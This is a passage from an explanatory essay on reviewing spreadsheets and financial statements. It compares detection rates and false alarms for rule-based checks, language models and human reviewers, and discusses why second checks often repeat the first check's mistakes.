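The short range makes figures within the sheet disagree. The six row totals add up to 712, but the two half-year totals add up to 691. The year's total is also 691, so cross-footing has to include the row totals to find the error. Adding up the inputs again also gives 712. A reader might miss the error, as about half of Anderson's participants did with an incomplete range. Tracing figures to their source documents doesn't reveal it, because every input is correct and none of the documents contains the total.

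The transposed digits conflict only with the payroll record. Nothing about 198 looks odd beside 214 for the second half.

The lease payment appears as 0 if the sheet displays whole thousands, so a reader may well ask why the equipment appears to cost nothing. A reviewer who only compares digits with the lease could still approve the payment, because the value entered and the figure in the lease are both 0.06.

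Omitting the audit makes total costs match the reviewer's estimate exactly, because the builder and the reviewer both started from a year with no audit. Even a reviewer who remembered to add 18 for the audit would expect 712, and the reported 694 would be within the threshold. A separate estimate for each type of cost would reveal the omission, as would a list of signed contracts.

The wrong growth rate seems correct even when checked against its source, because the market report and the sheet both give 5%. To catch the error, the reviewer has to notice the words "after inflation" and know that the rest of the forecast includes inflation. Someone who built a shadow model from the market report might notice this, but someone who recomputed revenue from the sheet's own inputs would get 1,050 again.

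Errors can also hide one another. Suppose the builder makes all five mistakes, and the expectation check leads someone to correct the lease. Costs are now 682 and revenue is 1,050, so profit is 368. That looks fine beside the 366 implied by the reviewer's estimates, but four errors remain, and the correct profit is 359.

Cross-footing then exposes the short range, and somebody adds the missing insurance. Profit falls to 347, which is 12 too low. The forecast now has one fewer error, but its profit is further from the correct figure.

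## What a more searching check costs in false alarms

Stricter checks catch more plausible errors but also flag more correct figures. In the five-error forecast, the wrong growth rate gave revenue of 1,050, which was 10 below the 1,060 that the reviewer expected. To catch that error, the reviewer would have to investigate differences as small as 10 instead of ignoring anything up to 30. The correct revenue of 1,071 and the correct costs of 712 differ from the reviewer's expected figures by 11 and 18, so the reviewer would flag those too.

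Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 figures, of which 10 are wrong, and flags 80% of the wrong figures and 5% of the correct ones. The reviewer then flags 10 × 0.8 = 8 wrong figures and 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50 correct ones, so only about one flag in seven marks a real error. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, the reviewer spends more than eight hours on the false alarms and 80 minutes on the real errors.

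In general, if a share π of the figures is wrong, the detection rate is d and the false positive rate is f, then

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

| Wrong figures in 1,000 | Detection rate | False positive rate | Wrong figures flagged | Correct figures flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 5% | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 10 | 99 | 9% |
| 10 | 80% | 1% | 8 | 10 | 45% |
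| 100 | 80% | 5% | 80 | 45 | 64% |

In the second row, the reviewer finds the last two errors but also raises about 50 more false flags. The extra checking is worth the time if a missed error could ruin a deal, but not if it would only make a staff rota slightly wrong.

The first and last rows describe equally good reviewers, but the reviewer in the last row has ten times as many errors to find. Because precision depends on how common errors are, precision in experiments is a poor guide to precision at work. The finance students that He and colleagues tested were right in more than 80% of their flags, but each document had about four planted errors. In the working spreadsheets that Powell and colleagues audited, only 117 of 381 issues turned out to be errors.

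### Fifteen accounting rules, then thirty

Panda's *FinVerBench* measures the trade-off between detecting errors and raising false alarms. It uses the accounts of 43 large US companies, whose statements have an average of 37 figures each. A program makes up to 46 copies of each company's statements and changes one figure in each copy, usually by 0.5% to 20%. Some changes break a sum within a statement, some make two statements disagree, for instance about net income, and others make this year's figures inconsistent with last year's. A fourth group tests how large a change has to be before a reviewer notices it.

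Panda first tried a program with 15 accounting rules, such as assets = liabilities + equity. It raised no false alarms and found 52.8% of the errors.

| Type of planted error | Altered sets of statements | Found by the 15 rules | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break between statements | 738 | 738 | 100% |
| Broken sum | 516 | 160 | 31% |
| Year-over-year inconsistency | 516 | 73 | 14% |
| Change of a set size | 172 | 55 | 32% |
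| Total | 1,942 | 1,026 | 52.8% |

The rules caught every break between statements because they compared exactly those figures. They allowed a difference of only 0.01%, so the size of an error hardly mattered. The program caught an error if a rule covered the altered figure and missed it otherwise. With a tolerance of 5%, the detection rate fell to 21.5%.

The lack of false alarms is less impressive than it sounds, because Panda chose rules that the clean statements satisfied exactly. For example, when a company didn't report total liabilities, Panda calculated them as assets minus equity, which guarantees that the clean balance sheet balances.

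Panda then extended the program to 30 rules. This version found every error, but it also flagged every clean set of statements, so its flags could not help a user tell which sets contained errors.

The new rules failed because the statements didn't list every item included in their totals. One rule required capital expenditure (spending on things like buildings and equipment) to equal all the cash used for investing. But that total also covers buying and selling companies and securities, which Panda's data didn't list separately. The two sides of such a rule could differ by more than 1,000% even in correct statements.

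Panda concludes that the program can't avoid this trade-off unless it understands the context. But these rules failed because the data were incomplete, and a full list of investing items would have added up. A company that checks its own spreadsheet normally has every row, so it can add many more tests without flagging correct figures.

### Fourteen models on the same statements

A reviewer who knows accounting should notice that some lines are missing. To test whether language models would notice, Panda gave 14 of them the same 43 clean and 62 altered sets of statements.

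| Reviewer | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and GPT-5.2, 5.4 and 5.5 (each) | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98% | 95% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 94% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 51% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| The 15 rules | 52% | 0% |

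Nine of the 14 models flagged 95% to 100% of the clean statements. Llama 4 Scout was little better, since it flagged clean statements almost as often as altered ones. Gemma 3 27B found only half of the errors, but it was better than Qwen 3 235B at telling altered statements from clean ones. Its detection rate exceeded its false positive rate by 29 percentage points, compared with 19 for Qwen.

F1 hides this problem here because 59% of the sets contain an error. A program that flags every set gets an F1 of 74%, higher than the 68% for the 15 rules, even though the rules never raised a false alarm. If only one set in 100 contained an error, flagging every set would give an F1 of 2%.

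Claude Sonnet 4's detection rate fell to 79% when Panda rounded away the stray decimals in the altered figures, but it still raised no false alarms. Rounding also lowered Qwen's detection rate, from 94% to 84%, but made no difference to Llama 4 Maverick's. Panda didn't retest every model with rounded figures.

Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both flagged everything, even though they are later models from the same company as Claude Sonnet 4. An organization that has tested one model as a reviewer therefore needs to test its replacement too.

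### Correct sums over incomplete lists

Panda examined GPT-4.1's explanations for its 41 false alarms. In 39 of them, the model had done the arithmetic correctly and found a real difference that wasn't an error. For Cisco, the model added cash, money owed by customers and inventory, and got $18.2 billion. The statement gave total current assets as $35.0 billion, so the model reported an error. The missing $16.8 billion consisted of other current assets, such as prepaid expenses, which the simplified statement didn't list.

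GPT-4.1 passed only two clean sets, those of UPS and Berkshire Hathaway, whose visible lines happened to add up roughly.

To avoid the Cisco mistake, the model needed to know that companies usually have other current assets, or to look them up in the full filing. A calculator would not have prevented the mistake, because it would only have shown that 18.2 does not equal 35.0.

The prompt encouraged the mistake by giving the models a checklist. One item was to check whether cash, money owed by customers and inventory add up to total current assets. Another was to check whether retained earnings had changed by net income minus dividends, which ignores share buybacks. The prompt also limited the models to flagging numbers that clearly don't add up, and by these checks Cisco's clearly don't. A model that followed the checklist literally would behave much like the program with 30 rules.

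The wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 4 had the same checklist and raised no false alarms. MiniMax M2.5 also flagged every clean set when Panda left out the checklist, but Panda didn't try this with any other model.

Panda has written another version of the prompt, with a warning that lists may be incomplete and an instruction not to flag a difference that missing lines could explain. There seem to be no published results for it yet. It would probably reduce false alarms, but models might also attribute real errors to missing lines. Suppose someone changes Cisco's inventory by 5%. The three visible assets already fell well short of the total and still do, so adding them up can't reveal the change. A model might still detect it from a stray decimal or by recalling the real figure, since company filings are probably in its training data.

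### How far the result can be trusted

The sample had only 43 clean sets, so Claude Sonnet 4's actual false positive rate could still be about 8%. At that rate, and with its 79% detection rate, checking 1,000 sets, 10 of which contain errors, would produce about 8 correct flags and 79 false ones.

The models also ran under different conditions. Panda ran the three GPT-5 models through OpenAI's coding agent and told them not to use tools. The record for Claude Sonnet 4 lists Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, but contains no such instruction. For MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek R1, more than half of the answers were not in the requested format, so Panda's program inferred the verdicts from keywords.

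Planting one error at a time may make the errors easier to find. *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested models that audit the work of AI agents, including trading agents. When a trading record contained a second defect, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's detection rate for the original defect fell from 93% to 30%. The model often reported the second one instead.

Panda's errors are also in static statements, so the results are weak evidence about live spreadsheets, where a wrong input may not create a contradiction to find.

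Some supposed false alarms may be real errors missing from the answer key. This happened in two tests of whether a formal version of a mathematical statement matched the original. In *Fyan* (2026), false alarms fell from 39 to 10 after the researchers checked the answer key. In one dataset in *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a numerical check flagged 41 statements marked correct in the answer key, and experts found defects in all of them. Gaps in the answer key are unlikely to explain GPT-4.1's false alarms, since Panda found innocent explanations for nearly all of them.

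### Later tests and longer instructions

No later study seems to have repeated Panda's test, and some later studies don't measure false alarms at all. *AUDITFLOW* (2026), which checks company filings, scores its verdicts by whether the system recognises known violations. *Diagnosing Fine-Grained Inconsistency Classification in Financial Disclosure Text* (2026) classifies the inconsistencies in passages already known to contain them.

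*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measures false alarms in AI reviews of scientific papers. The researchers planted 357 errors in copies of 30 papers and also had each AI reviewer read the originals. Other models and some automatic checks then judged whether the flags on the originals were false. For most systems, fewer than 10% of these flags were judged false.

The researchers' system raised 106 flags on 15 original astrophysics papers, and about three were false. That is about 3% of flags, which looks far better than Panda's rate, but Panda's rate is a share of clean documents. If the three false flags were in different papers, 20% of the papers had one. Mathematical flags were much less reliable than the rest. Across the leading systems, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

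The same study suggests that a reviewer can sometimes find more errors without raising more false alarms. GPT-5.5 reviewed the machine-learning papers twice, once with a one-sentence request for a referee report and once with 978 lines of instructions. The long instructions raised its detection rate from 64% to 81%. On the original papers, its false flags fell from 12 to 9, but the share of its flags that were false rose from 9% to 13% because its total flags fell proportionally more, from 131 to 69.

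The results for Claude Opus 4.7 were less encouraging. On the astrophysics papers, long instructions raised its detection rate from 37% to 53%, but also raised the share of false flags from 1% to 5%.

### When a model treats missing evidence as an error

Signal detection theory, the study of how people and machines pick out signals from noise, distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell correct numbers from wrong ones, and the criterion is how much evidence the reviewer needs before objecting. A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious lowers the criterion, and so finds more errors but also raises more false alarms. Better information can improve sensitivity, which lets the reviewer find more errors with fewer false alarms.

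*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both in five models that had to accept or reject restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a customer's requirements or broke exactly one, and when it broke one, the page always included a customer review that showed this. Some recommendations came with an account of the checks that another AI model had supposedly done.

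Such an account made the models more likely to flag an error, although one might expect the opposite. With a detailed account rather than none, the detection rate rose from about 99% to 100%, and the false positive rate rose from 39% to 60%. The models' sensitivity barely changed. Most of the increase in false positives came from three of the five models, while Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 changed little.

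In about 60% of the false alarms, the model's stated reason was that it couldn't tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with the restaurant's name eliminated that reason. With the most elaborate account, labels cut Gemma 3 27B's false positive rate from 58% to 30%. Simply recording what each piece of evidence refers to can therefore reduce false alarms as well as help a reviewer find errors.

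Many of the remaining false alarms came from counting a requirement as failed when no review confirmed that the restaurant met it. GPT-4.1 made a similar mistake with Cisco when it treated assets it couldn't see as nonexistent.

Chen and colleagues also calculate when the extra suspicion is justified. In 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, the detailed account prevents 7 missed errors and adds 105 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as harmful as a false alarm. If only 10 of the 1,000 were wrong, a missed error would have to be about 1,500 times as harmful.

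### What people do with false flags

A false flag wastes time and may make people take the next flag less seriously. Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, tested this on practising auditors who received red flags from a data analysis tool. The auditors were less sceptical when more of the flags were false. Consistently rewarding scepticism generally helped, but not when the false positive rate was higher. A check that detects more errors could therefore lead to fewer corrections if auditors stop following up its flags properly.

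Rewards can also backfire. NC State University's *encouraging skepticism in auditors* (2021) describes experiments that rewarded people for following up red flags that came to nothing. The reward made graduate students more likely to follow up on red flags, but it made professional auditors less likely to do so. Joseph Brazel, one of the researchers, thinks the professionals were surprised to be rewarded and were "quitting while they were ahead". He also thinks they had learned at work that scepticism is unwelcome when it finds nothing.

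Mark Peecher, who studies how auditors detect fraud, describes a similar change in a University of Illinois article. New auditors tend to see fraud where there is none. With experience, they learn not to "cry wolf", sometimes so well that they miss real fraud. Most of the models in Panda's test behaved more like the new auditors.

Research on other kinds of alarm gives mixed results. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers often make alarms very sensitive to avoid missing an emergency, and that operators who have heard many false alarms may respond slowly or not at all. But *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator studies in which drivers followed collision warnings about equally often regardless of the false alarm rate.

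The harm a false alarm does may depend on how easily people can recognise it. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) notes that false alarms often did more damage than misses in studies with difficult detection tasks, but that the two had similar effects on trust when the mistakes were easy to see. An accountant could dismiss the Cisco flag in seconds, but checking a flag on a formula in an unfamiliar workbook might take an hour and still leave the reviewer unsure.

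### Filtering the flags cheaply

A second model can reduce false alarms by filtering the flags before a person sees them. In the opening example, it would have to check only 58 figures instead of 1,000. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and rejects 90% of the false ones, about 7 true flags and 5 false ones remain, so most of the flags a person sees are now correct. But the overall detection rate falls from 80% to 72%.

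The first check can then flag figures more readily. *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), which uses language models to label passages of text, recommends this when the target is rare. The first pass includes borderline cases, and the second overturns those without a valid justification. Suppose the first check of the 1,000 figures finds 95% of the errors and wrongly flags 15% of the correct figures. After the same filter, between 8 and 9 true flags and about 15 false ones remain. The original single check did worse on both counts, with 8 true flags and 50 false ones.

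These calculations multiply the rates of the two checks, which is valid only if their mistakes are independent. *Agentic Security* (2026) warns that two models from the same family tend to fail on the same inputs, so the second check adds little.

Some evidence suggests that filtering can work in finance. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *FormaFin*, trained small models to translate the conditions in loan agreements, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings, into formulas. A program then applies each formula to the borrower's figures and flags any analysis by another model that gives a different answer. A formula runs without human review only if a separately trained model has written a provably equivalent one. An analyst has to handle the conditions on which the two models disagree. The system detected 95.6% to 99.7% of the errors in other models' analyses, but this detection rate doesn't show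 how many false flags the agreement test prevents.

Sorting flags by the model's own confidence takes even less work, but it doesn't work for every model. In the restaurant test, Gemma 3 27B's average confidence was 76 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 91 when it correctly accepted one. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the figures were 94.4 and 94.9, so its confidence was almost no help in identifying wrong rejections.

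People can also filter the flags, but they may struggle with those that a strict first check leaves. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, asked people to review matches made by face recognition software. The reviewers removed some of the false matches, but did worse when the software used a stricter threshold, presumably because the false matches that remained were between the faces that looked most alike.

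A filter also needs information that the first check lacked. If a second model only repeats GPT-4.1's addition for Cisco, it will get $18.2 billion again and confirm the false alarm. It can find the missing assets if it opens the full filing.

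## Whether a second check repeats the first one's mistakes

Panko wants several inspectors for each spreadsheet, some auditors build a shadow model, and people who use language models often ask one model to check another. A second check adds little if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

### The arithmetic of combined checks

If readers miss errors independently, the share they all miss is the product of their individual miss rates. By that calculation, three of Panko's students would together have missed about 5% of the errors, but his teams of three missed 17%.

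A gap of this size is what one would expect if some errors are much harder to find than others. Suppose half of the errors are easy, so that each reader finds 95% of them, and half are hard, so that each reader finds 31%. The average reader still finds 63%, but the share that survives three readers is

(0.05³ + 0.69³) / 2 ≈ 0.16

| Readers | Errors left if all are equally hard | Errors left if half are easy and half are hard |
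|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% |
| 2 | 14% | 24% |
| 3 | 5% | 16% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 8% |

The 95% and 31% are invented, and other splits would also fit the measured 17%. But the example shows that readers can miss the same errors without talking to each other.

In general, let m_i be the chance that a reader misses error i. The share of errors that gets past two readers of the same kind is

average of m_i² = (average of m_i)² + variance of m_i

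In the example this is 0.37² + 0.32² ≈ 0.24. Because the variance can't be negative, two readers of the same kind can do no better than if their errors were independent.

A different kind of check can do better than that. If the second check misses error i with probability b_i, the share that gets past both is

average of m_i × b_i = (average of m_i) × (average of b_i) + covariance of m_i and b_i

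The covariance is negative when the second check is good at finding the errors the first one misses. Suppose the second check finds 95% of the hard errors and 31% of the easy ones. It is no better than the first overall, but together they miss only 0.05 × 0.69 ≈ 3.5% of the errors.

Estimating the remaining errors from the overlap between two readers' lists is also less accurate when some errors are harder to find than others. If a spreadsheet has 100 errors, half easy and half hard, and two readers each find 63, with about 50 on both lists, the method gives a total of 63 × 63 / 50 ≈ 79. The readers have found 76 between them, so the estimate is that three errors remain, but the actual number is 24.

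All these figures assume that somebody follows up every error on either list. If the readers keep only the errors they both found, they have 50, fewer than either found alone. But requiring agreement reduces false alarms. If each reader independently flags 5% of the correct figures by mistake, nearly 10% of them will be on at least one list and only 0.25% on both.

### Bigger teams of readers

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) tested the effect of team size on code inspections in a real software project at Lucent Technologies. Over 18 months, the researchers studied 88 inspections, randomly assigning one, two or four reviewers to each, mostly from a pool of 11 experienced developers. Some pieces of code went to two separate teams. Nobody knew how many errors the code contained, so the researchers compared errors found per thousand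 lines.

Two reviewers found more errors than one, but four did no better than two. Splitting the same number of reviewers into two teams made no difference either.

Shared blind spots are a poor explanation for this result, because the reviewers seldom found the same errors. In the median inspection, no two reviewers listed the same error. Reviewers in teams of four also found about as many errors each as those in pairs, so the larger teams' combined lists should have been longer. Porter and colleagues suggest the meetings were the cause. Teams of four rejected a larger share of the issues their members had raised, possibly including some real errors. Only 13 inspections had teams of four, though, so this explanation is far from certain.

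The small overlap could be a bad sign, because the Lucent reviewers may have missed most of the errors. If two people each find 10% of the errors at random, only about 1% of the errors will appear on both lists.

In *Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?*, Panko and Halverson (1996) had 132 business students build an income forecast alone, in pairs or in fours to see which errors a group removes. Individuals made errors in 5.6% of cells, pairs in 3.8% and groups of four in 1.9%, but 64% of the forecasts by groups of four still contained an error.

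The groups were very good at eliminating omissions, which are hard for people to detect when reading alone. They also did well on what Panko and Halverson call Eureka errors, mistakes in logic that are easy to prove once somebody notices them. They had trouble with Cassandra errors, which one member may see but can't prove to the others. Typing errors often got through because they happened quickly, while the other members were looking away. That problem comes from building a spreadsheet together and shouldn't affect people who review a finished one.

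In the five-error forecast, the missing audit fee is probably a Eureka error, since anyone who produces the contract will convince the others. The wrong growth rate could easily be a Cassandra error, because one reviewer may suspect that the 5% excludes inflation while the others point out that the market report and the spreadsheet both give 5%. If the reviewers keep separate written lists, the objection will at least remain on record after the meeting.

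People may also try less hard when they share work with a colleague. In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, accounting students were less engaged and did significantly worse when they divided a task with a colleague than when they worked alone or divided it with a technological tool. But a second reader checks the same figures as the first instead of dividing the work, so the result may not apply.

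### Separately written programs that failed together

Engineers have long hoped that independently written programs would make different mistakes, so that one could expose another's errors. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, with instructions not to discuss the work. Each program read simulated radar data and determined whether to launch a missile interceptor. Once a program had passed 200 trial cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested version.

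The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the others all succeeded on more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same test is

1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. Their individual failure rates imply about 126 such tests in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

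Shared failures involved programs from both universities, so the students hadn't simply picked up bad habits from the same teacher. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, and rounding can make that comparison wrong in borderline cases. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but other students tested for only one of these. Knight and Leveson thought that some parts of a problem may just be harder than others, as in the example with easy and hard errors, and they didn't blame the specification.

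In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They tested 48 programs written in three languages by five coding tools, using models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with an expected 115. The most common shared mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

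Taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures per million tests from 387 to 131. However, about 218 of the 387 came from a single bad program, which two others could easily outvote. Trios that failed at all failed about 416 tests on average. A trio fails a test only if at least two of its members do, so voting can't remove these shared mistakes.

### A shadow model built from the same material

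A shadow model has an advantage over a vote because any disagreement prompts an investigation. Two programs can fail the same test with different wrong answers, which a comparison would reveal. Knight and Leveson's count of shared failures therefore overstates how many someone comparing the outputs would miss.

On the other hand, their programmers at least had a carefully tested specification. Auditors using "control around" rely on the spreadsheet's own documentation, users and inputs, so their shadow model would catch the short range in the five-error forecast but would probably repeat the other four errors.

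Someone who started from the payroll record, the lease, the full set of contracts and the market report might catch all five. Knight and Leveson's result is still a reason for caution, because people who have no contact with each other can misread the same difficult passage. A second builder might also overlook the words "after inflation".

### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies, so they are not fully independent reviewers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both got wrong. Among 71 models on one set of questions, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On another set, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared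 with 13% by chance.

Models from the same company were more likely to make the same errors, and so were pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. Part of this agreement could come from faulty answer keys, which would mark accurate models wrong for giving the same correct answer. But if the pattern holds for newer models, an organization that replaces both of its models with more accurate ones may see fewer errors overall, with a larger share of them common to both models.

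A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it. A group of people can likewise overrule the one member who has noticed an error.

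The closest evidence on numerical estimates comes from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, whereas it is typically between 0.1 and 0.3 among human forecasters.

This matters for expectation checks. If n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, the typical error of their average is smaller by a factor of

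√((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

For three models with ρ = 0.77 the factor is 0.92, so consulting all three removes only 8% of the typical error, compared with 32% for three people with ρ = 0.2 (a factor of 0.68). If three models all estimate costs at about 628,000, their agreement is not much more reassuring than a single estimate.

### Models reviewing their own work

Answering a question and checking an answer are different tasks, so two models could share many mistakes when answering and still be useful to each other as reviewers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 models solve problems and then judge solutions written by themselves, by related models and by models from other families. They measured the benefit as

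gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 problems right, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers. If it also accepts 60% of the wrong ones, 79% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 9 points. If it accepts only 20% of the wrong ones, the gain is 22 points.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. A checker accepted more wrong answers when its own solutions were more similar to the solver's. Models that were better at solving the problems were no better at improving their own answers, possibly because reasoning models already check themselves as they work. Qwen3 models, for example, wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions. Checking also helped more in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where a checker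 needs the same knowledge as the solver.

A reviewer can detect many errors without significantly improving accuracy. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), models reviewing their own answers detected errors at the highest rate of any arrangement, but they also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy didn't improve significantly. A reviewer from another model family detected fewer errors but produced the only significant improvement in accuracy. It made 2.3 rejections for each useful repair, compared with 6.6 for self-review.

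A second check may miss some errors because they appear in the model's own answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often leave an error alone in their own answer but correct the same error when it comes from someone else. Adding just the word "Wait" after the error prompted many corrections, so the models evidently had the knowledge they needed. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) argued for reviewing the work in a new session, where the model no longer sees it as its own. A later analysis by the same author, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), found little benefit, with an F1 of 28.6% for fresh sessions and 27.1% for the original one, a difference that could easily be chance.

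Song also tested a second reviewer on 30 documents written by Claude Opus 4.6, a mixture of computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors in total. Two fresh reviews by Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. A cheaper model from another company was no better than Opus reviewing its own work.

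### People checking figures that came from AI

The second check is often a person. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), the closest test to financial review, asked 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed one table and one figure, described as coming from an AI. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and based the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made in earlier work.

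| What was wrong with the figure | Share of people who caught it |
|---|---|
| A slip such as two confused digits | 82% |
| A real value from the wrong year or category | About 77% |
| A value that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

The table was on the same screen, so people only had to find the right cell and compare, but nearly one in five still accepted an error in the digits. Putting the source beside a figure therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone compares them properly, and a program could do the comparison better. The rules were on the screen too, but applying them took some understanding, and most people failed to do so correctly.

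People who liked AI missed more of the errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, when they had to type in the right value after a rejection. A company that wants its reviewers to object freely might therefore have someone else make the corrections.

The participants weren't accountants, and nobody checked the same figures without the AI label, so the study can't show whether the label made people less careful. Research on accounting professionals suggests that it could work either way, although the two findings here don't measure how often people catch errors. *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence* describes an experiment in which managers decided how far to adjust a complex estimate after an audit. According to the Wisconsin School of Business, managers whose companies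 used AI accepted an amount nearly 20% closer to the auditor's figure when that figure came from AI. For a real patent, that would change its value by about $1 million. By contrast, Gies College of Business (2026) describes auditors who feel that AI threatens the adequacy of their skills and defensively discount good AI-based advice.

### Making the second check more independent

Hiding the first answer can make a second check more independent. The best evidence for this comes from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with an AI suggestion attached. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The paper also cites a study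 in which wrong prompts from detection software led readers to miss cancers they had read correctly without help.

A finance manager could apply this by writing down an estimate before looking at the reported total. It isn't clear how much this would help, and requiring it could backfire. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) warns that required checks can become a formality or make people more attached to a mistaken initial view.

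Anderson's experiment also gives some support for using a different method for the second check. The average person found about 39% of the errors across the seven types tabulated earlier, and the average checking program found 30%. If chance alone decides who finds an error within each type, two people would together miss 42% of the errors, while one person and one program would miss 40%. The program finds fewer errors alone, but adding it to one person's check would catch slightly more than adding a second person because it catches different errors.

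Starting from different inputs seems to be the least tested option. Knight and Leveson gave all their programmers the same specification, and Song's reviewers all read the same documents. Yet it is the only option that can reliably catch some errors, such as the transposed salaries. To measure the benefit, researchers could plant errors in a spreadsheet's inputs and documentation, then have some people build shadow models from the altered versions and others from the original records.
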